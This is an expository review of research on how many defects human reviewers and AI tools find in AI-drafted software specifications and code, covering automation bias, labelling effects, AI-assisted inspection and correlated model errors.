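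Software can also find some mistakes before a person reads anything. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people to formalise this requirement: at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. A participant with a background in logic wrote:

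F[0,30](speed > 100 → G[0,20] speed > 100)

Every possible journey satisfies the formula, although it looks reasonable. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, as it is for a parked car, the condition before the arrow is false at that moment. That makes the if-then statement true, which satisfies the formula. If the speed never drops that low, it stays above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, which also satisfies the formula. The formula should have used "and" instead of the arrow.

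Dokhanchi and colleagues' tool detects formulas that are always true or can never be true, as well as parts of a formula that are redundant or make no difference. Such checks don't require information about what the user wanted, so it makes sense to run them on every AI-drafted formula before asking anyone to approve it. They would still miss a wrong number, such as the £500 limit.

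## Are defects harder to catch when an AI wrote the draft?

The estimate that one careful reviewer finds about 25 percent of the defects comes from specifications that people wrote. An AI draft could be harder to review because it contains different kinds of defects, because its fluent wording makes the same defects harder to notice, or because people check a machine's work less carefully. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, a new checklist would help with unfamiliar defects, but it would not help a reviewer who isn't reading closely.

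### Which defects AI drafts contain

Analysts at Fincons, an IT consultancy, had written 19 user stories for software that tracks where and when a company may show a film. In mid-2024, Pasquale, Piemontese and colleagues gave three language models summaries of the same background documents and asked them for user stories about the same feature (*Exploring the Use of LLMs for Requirements Specification*, 2025). A rule-based program checked the form of each story. Two of the researchers then scored its meaning on five criteria, such as whether it gave a clear reason and avoided ambiguous language, and rejected any story that was unacceptable on at least one.

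| Number of stories | Analysts (19 stories) | GPT-3.5 (13) | GPT-4o (20) | Llama 3 70B (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several requests joined in one story | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Inconsistent format | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated statement of role or goal | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| At least one of these defects of form | 7 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected on meaning | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

GPT-4o and Llama made fewer mistakes of form than the analysts, but the researchers rejected a slightly larger share of the models' stories for problems with meaning. The samples were so small that one or two different verdicts would change the ranking. The analysts' language was the least ambiguous, though contradictions were less common in the models' stories.

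All three models left out several of the analysts' stories because the background documents contained little or nothing about them. The analysts had apparently relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. Similarly, a model has no information about how a bank wants to treat a jammed cash machine unless someone provides it. A reviewer who knows the bank might notice that the rule is missing, but an outsider probably wouldn't.

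A larger comparison had 30 copies of each of ten models interview a simulated customer about software for running a summer camp. Quattrocchi, Pasquale and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Generate User Stories and Assess Their Quality?*, set the resulting 13,958 stories beside those of 30 students who had interviewed a human customer. Depending on the model, the AI stories covered between 58 and 96 percent of 53 reference stories, and the students' covered 53 percent. The models therefore seem less likely than students to omit standard requirements. (A program decided which stories matched, which may have favoured conventional wording.)

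On average, about 1 percent of one student's stories had a match in another student's set, compared with 25 to 56 percent for two copies of the same model. A second draft from the same model will probably repeat many of the gaps in the first.

Quattrocchi and colleagues had one of the models, Claude 3 Opus, score the meaning of the stories, after checking that its scores agreed closely with those of human judges. It rejected 9 percent of the reference stories, 15 percent of the students' stories, and 17 to 77 percent of the models' stories, depending on the model. The models' main weakness was leaving out the reason for a requirement. GPT-4 averaged 1.5 out of 3 for giving a clear reason, compared with 2.7 for the students.

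When a requirement is missing its reason, other defects are harder to find. "The system shall refuse withdrawals above £500 a day" looks fine by itself. If the sentence continued "so that a thief can take at most £300", the mistake would be obvious.

All these models are more than two years old, so the percentages are out of date, but one trend may still matter. The share of stories with defects of form fell from 56 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 2 percent for its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share rejected on meaning fell much less, from 48 to 33 percent. If that pattern has continued, a current draft may look almost flawless and still have defects of substance.

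Studies disagree about whether people or models write better requirements. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Generation of Explainability Requirements and Software Explanations From User Reviews*, showed eight engineers 58 pairs of requirements without revealing which were human-written. The engineers preferred the human version to the ChatGPT 3.5 version by 296 choices to 168, mostly for its relevance and correctness. Hymel and Johnson (2025), in *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering*, found that evaluators rated a model's requirements as better aligned with what was needed. Hymel and Johnson work for Crowdbotics, which sells AI development tools.

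Findings about the kinds of defect are more consistent. In *From Reviews to Requirements* (2026), AI-written user stories were as readable as experts' or slightly more so, but often repeated or overlapped one another. *ReqInOne* (2025) describes drafts with subjective words, such as "appropriate" and "user-friendly", and requirements with no basis in the source text. Invented requirements are a particular problem for reviewers because they can be clear, consistent and testable even though nobody asked for them.

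On the benchmark in *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), 59 AI-written formal specifications and 50 human-written ones passed an automated check, but largely for different problems. The Lean files that Wang and colleagues checked had missing input constraints, which suggests one thing for reviewers of formal AI drafts to look for.

Complete AI drafts can also have many defects. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a specification for a large change to a coding tool. Abenhaïm skimmed the AI's draft and then had the AI compare it repeatedly with the existing program. The first thirteen passes led to about 85 corrections, and the fourteenth found nothing. That is about 1.5 corrections per page of the final 55-page document, close to the 1.7 defects per page that JPL's inspectors found in requirements. The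 specification went from covering 110 files to 160 as the AI found connections its first draft had omitted.

In Abdo and Brom's *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026), an AI reviewer reported at least one defect serious enough to block approval in 15 of 20 AI-written planning documents. Neither study compared AI drafts with human-written documents, and both relied on an AI to count defects. Still, their results don't support the idea that defects in AI drafts are already rare.

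Human approval doesn't remove every defect from AI-drafted specifications. AI agents translated or drafted the 2,705 formal specifications in Ye, Lou and colleagues' *Vero* benchmark (2026), and human curators approved each stage. Machine-checked proofs later exposed several errors that the curators had missed.

### Whether fluent wording hides a defect

Software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026) that an AI's mistakes are harder to see than a person's. In Spinellis's account, human errors have many causes, such as slips, memory lapses and overconfidence, and a reviewer who thinks differently from the author can often notice them. But a language model writes by choosing probable next words, so even its faulty code looks like correct code.

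Spinellis adds that a programmer who changes an unfamiliar system without AI has to understand it first, or the change will probably fail. A reviewer, however, can approve an AI's change while wrongly believing that they understand it. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they can explain everyday devices such as sewing machines and can openers, and Spinellis expects people to do the same with algorithms and software designs.

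The argument is about code, and how strongly it applies to specifications probably depends on the defect. A wrong limit of £500 looks equally plausible whether a model or an analyst wrote it. Fluency could matter more for an invented rule, such as a fraud alert after three refused withdrawals, because a confidently worded, well-formed sentence resembles real bank policy. An omission has no wording, but neat headings and numbered criteria might make a reader assume that nothing is missing.

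Some experiments are relevant to parts of the argument. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote programs containing the kinds of mistakes students make. Judges mistook 164 of the 196 AI-written programs for human work. They also rated the errors as more plausible than real students' errors (an average of 4.27 compared with 3.78).

This doesn't show that the AI's errors were harder to find. The rating scale gave higher scores to errors that reflected a single clear misconception, and more than two thirds of the AI's errors were wrong conditions or mistakes at the edge of a range. A reviewer who knew this might find them more easily than the messier mistakes of real students.

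People judge AI text partly by its appearance. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on how long and formal a model's answers were and how many citations they had. A language model can write a long, formal answer with many citations whether or not the content is right.

*Adapt the Object to the Subject* (Unterbusch, Frattini and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to specification review. In this study, 31 practitioners each rated 20 requirements. A model had written half of them to suit the practitioner's field, and the rest came from public collections. Practitioners felt more confident about working with the tailored requirements, mainly because these resembled requirements from their own jobs. The practitioners' confidence did not change when the model added flaws to its requirements, such as subjective language and weak verbs.

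That result fits the plausibility argument, but it also has a less worrying explanation. The flaws were mild, and people who know a field can often work out what a loosely worded requirement means. The practitioners were also rating the requirements rather than searching them for defects.

Reviewers can't rely on writing style to know when to be suspicious. Evaluators in *ReqBrain* (2025) tried to distinguish human-written requirements from those generated by a model trained to write requirements. Only 50.7 percent of the requirements they judged to be human-written actually were.

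If reviewers found a smaller share of the defects in AI drafts, the cause might be the mix of defects rather than the fluency of the writing. Suppose a human draft has ten defects of wording and ten of substance, and a reviewer finds four of the wording defects and one of the substance defects, or 25 percent of the total. An AI draft of the same system has five defects of wording and ten of substance. If the reviewer catches each kind at the same rate as before, they find two wording defects and one substance defect, or 20 percent.

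The reviewer is no worse at noticing any particular defect, and misses 12 in the AI draft compared with 15 in the human one. The detection rate is lower for the AI draft because it contains fewer easy defects. To test Spinellis's argument, researchers would have to keep the defects the same and change only the surrounding prose, which nobody appears to have done.

### Following a machine that is wrong

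*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the research on whether people check machines too little. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than the task requires, and it occurs mainly when other work competes for attention. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough.

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow a tool's wrong advice, as when a developer approves the AI's £500 limit despite having the bank's £300 policy to hand. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem that the tool didn't flag, as when a developer never thinks about jammed machines because the draft doesn't mention them. An error of omission is a mistake by the reviewer, whereas an omission in a specification is a defect in the document.

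Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as beginners, and teams were susceptible too. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias.

An experiment with radiologists shows how large the effect can be. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays on a standard scale, with a suggested category beside each one. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the experimenters had made some of them wrong.

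| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misclassified more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. They could have reached their own verdict from the X-ray, whereas a developer reviewing a specification often has less evidence to check it against.

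Accountability has shown more promise than instructions. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found less automation bias among people who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. That is a reason to have a named person approve a specification, provided that person expects somebody to check later for what they missed.

Specification review differs from these experiments because an X-ray exists independently of the AI's suggestion, while an AI-drafted specification is both the suggestion and the thing under review. The closest result for specifications is Kaufman and Murali's finding that incomplete AI-written explanations made programmers more confident but no more accurate.

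### What changes when reviewers know that an AI wrote it

Experiments on code have not found that people examine work less closely after learning that an AI produced it. We would expect them to if they simply trusted machines more than colleagues.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each passage was labelled for some reviewers and not others. Reviewers looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 percent where the code was more complex. The label did not change how far their eyes jumped, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness.

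Twenty of the 32 reviewers said they had applied the same criteria to labelled and unlabelled code. Fourteen used the prompt printed in the label, either as background or as a requirement to check the code against. This suggests that the reviewer of an AI-drafted specification should see the original request beside it. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not measure how many each reviewer found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

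*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) describes three other studies that found distrust. Gai and colleagues found that reviewers at a Chinese technology company rated engineers who had used AI as 9 percent less competent, although reviewers who used AI themselves barely marked them down. In an earlier study by Huang and colleagues, software engineers rejected patches more often when a label attributed the patches to a machine. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments on various kinds of work and found that people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI.

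Butler and colleagues then ran their own test with 447 engineers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code, with varying notes about whether the author had used AI and whether they were junior or senior. The note about AI use had no detectable effect on ratings of the code or its author, or on the number of comments. Its estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was −0.03 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06).

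Some engineers may have overlooked the note. The engineers mentioned AI in 12 percent of their written feedback on code that had the note and in 3 percent of their feedback on code that didn't. They did rate identical code lower for quality, readability and security when the author was junior. If rank affects reviews of specifications too, an AI draft that a senior colleague sends round under their own name could get an easier review than it deserves.

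Three of the four pieces of code contained planted bugs, yet some engineers submitted reviews with no comments. Partway through the study, the researchers began requiring at least one comment. They report how many comments the engineers made but not how many bugs the engineers found, so detection could have differed even where the numbers of comments were equal.

Records of everyday work are harder to interpret. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-labelled changes drew slightly more human comments than other changes by the same author. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that on public GitHub projects, 40.1 percent of pull requests by AI agents had no reviewer except the developer who had started the agent. The figure for human pull requests was 21.5 percent.

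Agarwal and colleagues also found that the share of merged AI pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about the 14 percent seen for human pull requests by early 2026. They cite a study by Yu and colleagues that found the opposite trend, with individual reviewers approving more AI changes and commenting less over time. Either complacency or better code could explain that pattern.

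The answer also depends on what researchers count as review. AI changes get more independent review than human ones if the developer who started the agent counts as an independent reviewer, but less if that developer counts as the author. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) treats every pull request without comments as unreviewed, because its data can't distinguish silent approvals from changes nobody read.

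These studies give little reason to think that an "AI-written" label makes reviewers careless. They don't rule out automation bias, because the radiologists were biased by seeing an answer before settling on their own, and a developer reading an AI draft is in the same position with or without a label. Labeling every draft is therefore unlikely to do much harm or good, especially as developers who use Kiro or Spec Kit already know that an AI wrote the text.

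### The experiment that would settle it

No published experiment appears to have compared how well people find known defects in AI-drafted and human-written specifications. Until one does, 25 percent remains a reasonable estimate of the share of defects that one careful reviewer will catch in either kind. A somewhat lower estimate would be prudent for an AI draft with few wording defects.

To run the experiment, researchers could give the same interview notes to human analysts and to an AI tool, and ask both for a requirements document of about 20 pages in the same format. Experts who weren't told whether a person or the AI wrote each document would then search them all and list the defects by type. Next, the researchers would correct those defects and plant the same wrong limit, contradiction, ambiguity and missing case in every document. A person would word the planted defects in the human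 documents, and a model would word those in the AI documents.

Reviewers would then search for the planted defects. The researchers would tell half of the reviewers that an AI had written the document and the other half that an analyst had, regardless of who actually wrote it.

| Comparison | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Original defects in AI and human drafts, by type | Whether AI drafts contain different defects |
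| Same planted defects and same label, but AI or human prose | Whether fluent wording hides defects |
| Same document with an AI label or a human label | Whether people check a machine's work less |

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists a partly similar experiment on code, in which 385 developers decided whether to accept correct and incorrect revisions labeled as human or AI work. An experiment on specifications would also need to count false alarms, because reviewers who distrust AI might simply object to more of the text.

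The documents should come from the reviewers' own field. Unterbusch and colleagues describe two earlier studies of requirements written in the passive voice. The passive caused serious trouble for students reading unfamiliar material but was practically harmless at a company whose staff knew the subject.

Most inspection experiments have been too small to detect a modest difference. If each reviewer reads one document, the number needed in each group is roughly:

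n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of reviewers' detection rates, and δ is the difference the researchers want to detect. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. In the 1995 NASA run, σ was about 12 percentage points for the general documents. Detecting a fall from 25 to 20 percent would therefore take about 90 reviewers per group, or 180 in all, compared with the 14 in that run.

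If each person instead reviewed one AI-drafted document and one human-drafted document about different systems, and their two scores correlated at 0.5, about 45 people would be enough to compare the prose. Butler and colleagues recruited 447 engineers from one company in four weeks, though each had only four short pieces of code to read. At the pace of the JPL and Lucent inspections, each reviewer would need about four hours for two 20-page documents, or about 180 hours in total for 45 reviewers.

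## Do reviewers catch more with an AI assistant?

A language model can both write and check a specification, and many teams already use AI to review code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, an AI tool reviewed 84 percent of changes by the end of the study. Human reviewers usually find 25 percent of defects. In two controlled experiments, AI assistance did not make people better at finding known problems. But both experiments used models that are now out of date, and tests from 2026 show that newer models find many defects that people overlook.

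### Students checking requirements with ChatGPT

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) had 34 computer engineering students inspect two requirements documents, one with ChatGPT and one without. The documents described the video games Arkanoid (40 requirements, 21 with known problems) and Snake (39 requirements, 19 with known problems). Half the students used ChatGPT for the first document, and the other half used it for the second, a week later. After a lesson on inspection, the students worked through each document without a time limit, using a spreadsheet to mark which of nine types of problem each requirement had, if any, and whether the problem was likely to cause harm.

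The researchers scored each student with F1, a measure that combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the detection rate, and precision is the share of a reviewer's reports that are correct. If a specification has ten defects and a reviewer makes eight reports, five of which each identify a different defect, the reviewer has a recall of 50 percent, a precision of 62.5 percent and an F1 of about 56 percent. Broccia and colleagues calculated F1 for each type of problem and averaged the results.

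Students' F1 scores were about 8 points lower with ChatGPT than without it. They took just as long, and they were no better or worse at judging which of the problems they had found were harmful. The 95 percent intervals around the two average scores overlap, so the true difference could be much smaller than 8 points. F1 combines missed problems and false alarms into one score, so it doesn't show whether the students missed more problems or raised more false alarms.

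Broccia and colleagues suspect that students left part of the inspection to ChatGPT and read less carefully, which would be automation bias. But students would also have scored lower if they had read as carefully as before and then accepted some bad advice from ChatGPT.

The students did better in the second session, and the analysis suggests that ChatGPT affected how much they learned. Those who started without it improved by about 12 points, and those who started with it improved by 6 or 7. This result is tentative because, with only two groups and two sessions, a difference in learning and a direct effect of ChatGPT both show up as one group improving more than the other, and the analysis relies on a statistical model to separate them.

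The experiment also covers a narrow part of specification review. Its participants were undergraduates using ChatGPT models available in May 2025. Six of the nine problem types concern wording, such as weak verbs, vague pronouns and negative phrases. The other three are contradictions, conflicting numbers and ambiguities. A cash machine limit of £500 instead of £300 would count as a problem only if another requirement gave a different number, and a missing rule about jammed machines would not count at all. The result is a reason not to give beginners a chatbot for checking wording, but it is weak evidence on whether one would help experienced reviewers find wrong or missing rules.

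### Developers who start from an AI's review

For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) recruited 29 developers, all but one of them working professionally at the time. The developers reviewed programs of 75 to 528 lines, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues in total. The issues ranged from duplicated code to errors in logic, but none made a program crash.

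Each developer reviewed up to three programs under different conditions. In one condition, they started from nothing. In another, they started from a review by ChatGPT (then running on GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers that it came from an AI.

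| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues in the review provided | none | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All issues reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues but no more of the planted ones. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2, additional issues that people found without help averaged 1.8, and additional issues from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. In one program, ChatGPT missed a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of base 16.

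The developers mostly commented on the lines that ChatGPT had commented on. Without an AI review, different people looked at different parts of the program, which is useful when a team combines its comments.

Suppose a person working alone finds 50 percent of the issues and ChatGPT finds 42 percent. If the person's misses were unrelated to ChatGPT's, their combined lists would contain about 71 percent (1 − 0.50 × 0.58). The developers who saw ChatGPT's list first ended up with 50 percent. Some of the gap may be because people and ChatGPT find the same easy issues, but Tufano and colleagues attribute the result partly to the developers searching less.

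The experiment had 24 reviews in each condition, so it could have missed a real effect. Based on its published standard error, the data are consistent with ChatGPT's review lowering a 50 percent chance of finding an issue to about 33 percent, raising it to about 66 percent, or anything in between.

The perfect review did not save time either, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. But they kept its comments, and their final reviews usually contained every planted issue. The quality of the final review therefore depended heavily on the AI's list. If a current model's list contains far more of the defects than GPT-4's did, a reviewer who starts from it and adds little will probably still submit a better review than one who works alone.

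This only works if reviewers can also reject bad comments. On average, the developers kept 89 percent of the issues in ChatGPT's reviews. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review*, Crupi, Tufano and Bavota (2026) checked 292 comments that GPT-4 Turbo had made and human reviewers had not. They judged only about 40 percent to be meaningful. The two studies used different code, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that reviewers accept many comments of little value.

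Crupi and colleagues also found that GPT-4 Turbo raised only 10 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised in the same changes. However, most of its meaningful comments were ones the reviewers had not made.

### How many defects AI finds by itself

In an early test on requirements, *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?* (Seifert, Jöckel and colleagues, 2025) repeated an inspection experiment with GPT-4 Turbo in place of the student reviewers. The model reviewed with no set method, with a checklist and with perspective-based reading. It reported few defects, and its reports rarely matched the list of known defects and changed little with the instructions.

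*Two Truths and A Lie?* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models on 13 requirements for a robotic arm on the International Space Station. Three experts first judged each requirement on nine criteria, such as whether it was necessary, complete and unambiguous. They found a problem in about 26 percent of these 117 judgments. Each model then judged the same requirements on the same criteria 100 times.

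Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, found a median of 33 percent of the problems, with individual runs ranging from 13 to 50 percent. It also raised a false alarm in 11 percent of the judgments where the experts saw no problem. Because most judgments had no problem, this amounts to nine or ten false alarms for every ten problems found. The best Anthropic model tested found a median of 47 percent. Newer models did not always do better than older ones.

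The models almost always missed unnecessary or incorrect requirements, even though they had a description of the project to compare the requirements with. A requirement counts as incorrect if it does not accurately represent the need behind it, as with the £500 limit.

The test has only 13 requirements, and its answer key depends on the judgment of three people. Shefa and colleagues gave the models brief instructions without worked examples, so a purpose-built tool might do better. Still, the study is the most direct recent evidence on requirements, and it doesn't support using AI as the only reviewer.

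AI has done better on longer documents with planted errors. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text. An initial set proved too easy for the models, so Litvak made the errors subtler. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. According to Litvak, the best system in a similar test across eight other subject areas caught 71.6 percent of planted errors.

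The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. A specification that never mentions jammed cash machines has the same kind of defect.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, and most of them did not match a planted error, though some of those probably pointed to real weaknesses in the original papers. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about an hour and 40 minutes to sort the comments on each paper.

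The strongest results come from code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 changes to public software projects that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found only afterwards. AI agents then reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug.

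The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its five most important comments 71.9 percent of the time. A model from five months earlier did so 47.7 percent of the time. The agent found 79.6 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent of those discovered after merging. The second figure is good evidence for AI assistance, because people had missed those bugs.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1 percent of the bugs. They chose the bugs so that people had caught all of the first half and none of the second. The combined rate is therefore the average of 100 percent for the first half and 64.2 percent, the agent's rate, for the second. It does not measure how many bugs people catch when they work with an agent.

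Agents did worse on large changes and on bugs not visible in the changed lines. On two private code collections at a large company, where reviewers more often need to know the wider project, detection rates fell by up to 25.5 points. Specification review is closer to these harder cases, because contradictions can be between pages far apart and spotting a wrong limit requires knowledge of the bank. People were better than agents at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but agents were better at finding severe bugs.

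### When the checker resembles the author

Suppose one model drafts a specification and another checks it, and each overlooks 30 percent of the possible errors. If they overlook errors independently, both will miss only 9 percent, but if they overlook the same errors, the check will catch none of the 30 percent that the first model missed.

Models might miss the same errors because they learned from much the same text, so if one judges a wrong rule plausible, another may too. Even very different models may lack the same information, such as the bank's withdrawal policy.

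Several studies have found that models make the same mistakes:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time.
- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77. The usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.
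- *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong, as do models with shared characteristics.

It is less clear how much a team gains by choosing a checker from a different company. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found no distinguishable difference in correlation between same-family and different-family models, but it tested only small models on numerical estimates.

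In Litvak's results, all eleven ranked systems missed the same seven of 100 errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, so their misses were clearly related. But pooling their findings raised the total caught from 71 to 93, so many of the misses were not shared. Running the same model three times found no additional errors.

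Zietsman (2026) had four AI tools review five short functions, five times each. The functions contained errors that only someone familiar with a particular field would recognise. The table shows how many of the five reviews caught each error.

| Planted error | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Start of the gas trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
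| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship identification numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity bills | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude's reviews presented the swapped times as the official rule, while Gemini's caught the mistake. A second model helped here, but none of the four caught the error in the diagnosis codes. Amazon Q runs on a Claude model, yet it missed errors that Claude caught.

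The test is tiny, and Zietsman designed it to expose shared blind spots. In a separate test with textbook errors, such as a wrong rule for leap years, Claude caught all five errors planted in code that Claude had written. A model can therefore find mistakes in work from its own family, at least when the mistakes are well known. The coding tool that Abenhaïm used also corrected its own specification, because it could compare the draft with an existing program.

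A written reference may therefore help more than another model. In an early version of Zietsman's test, the function descriptions stated the correct conventions, and Zietsman had to remove them because Claude could compare the code with the description. A bank could give the checking model a similar reference, such as its withdrawal policy, the original request and notes from meetings with customers. Shefa and colleagues' results show that background documents alone don't guarantee success, but without them a model has no basis for objecting to £500.

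Teams that use several models should also keep every model's comments, as inspection teams do. On the questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5 percent). For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right. A vote discards correct answers that only a minority of models give. Keeping every comment preserves them, but a person then has to decide which comments are right.

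An AI may find more problems that a human reviewer missed than problems that another AI missed. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. Among pairs of criticisms from two different AIs, 21 percent made the same point about the same part of the paper, compared with about 3 percent for two people and 5 percent for a person and an AI.

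No human reviewer had made about a quarter of the AI criticisms, and the scientists judged 82 percent of these correct. They rated 60 percent of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the AI reviewers made more factual mistakes than the best human reviewers. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI can complement human reviewers but should not replace them.

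### Reading before or after the AI's list

Tufano and colleagues suggest showing developers the AI's review only after they have submitted their own comments. Broccia and colleagues similarly recommend using a model after a manual inspection. Neither team tested this order, but research on other tasks gives it some support.

In *First Impressions* (2026), people judged products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced their opinions more when they read it before the reviews than after. The reviews had the same influence whether they came first or second. A developer who reads an AI's verdict before the draft may be swayed in the same way, although the participants weren't searching for defects.

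Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compared two ways of combining human and AI judgment. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the alternative, the person and the AI answer separately, and a second person settles any disagreement without seeing AI advice. The researchers used more than 41,000 recorded judgments from ten datasets to calculate how the alternative would have performed on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and recognising false headlines.

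Separate judgments were more accurate in all ten datasets, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. They required a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. People still did better with the AI's advice than without it, including those who performed best on their own.

Reading first may make people less willing to accept correct advice from the AI. When the AI was right and disagreed with a person's initial judgment, the person accepted its advice only 34 percent of the time. A second person without the advice reached the correct answer 71 percent of the time. Reviewers who have already approved a requirement may likewise dismiss a valid objection to it, so a colleague should judge the points that only the AI raised.

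That colleague will sometimes side with a wrong comment. When the AI was wrong and disagreed with the first person, the second person rejected its answer 47 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for people who received the advice directly. Separate judgments did better overall because the AI was right in 77 percent of all cases. In Shefa and colleagues' test, only about half of Claude's objections to requirements were right, so the advantage might shrink or disappear.

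Specification review also differs from these tasks because a reviewer can overlook a defect without forming an opinion about it, so accepting an AI's comment on a missing rule may be easier than reversing a diagnosis. The developers who kept 89 percent of ChatGPT's points weren't reluctant to accept them.

No published experiment appears to have compared reading a specification before seeing an AI's comments with reading it afterward, or to have shown that a 2026 model helps reviewers find more defects in specifications. Reading first is still the better default. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment saved no time by starting from an AI's list, so most of the extra time that reading first takes is probably spent sorting the AI's comments at the end. Reviewers who read first also search for defects on their own, which is most valuable for finding the omissions and wrong values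 that models tend to miss.

By a rough calculation, a careful reviewer who finds 25 percent of the defects and a separate AI check that finds 33 to 47 percent would together find about 50 to 60 percent, provided that their misses are unrelated. If the AI's list already includes everything the reviewer found, the total stays at 33 to 47 percent. The AI's rates come from only 13 requirements, and the defects in that test differ from those in the inspection experiments, so a team should measure the gain on its own documents before relying on it.

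## How many defects remain after several people have reviewed a draft?

The rough estimate for a careful reviewer plus a separate AI check assumed that which defects one misses is unrelated to which defects the other misses. The same assumption gives a simple formula for any number of human reviewers. Experiments on requirements documents show that the formula is too optimistic, and that even 27 people reading the same document miss about a fifth of its defects.

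### The formula for independent reviewers

Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of finding any given defect, and therefore misses it with probability 1 − p. If reviewers miss defects independently, all k of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share of defects that at least one reviewer finds is then:

share found = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 25 percent, two reviewers would find 44 percent of the defects, three would find 58 percent and ten would find 94 percent.

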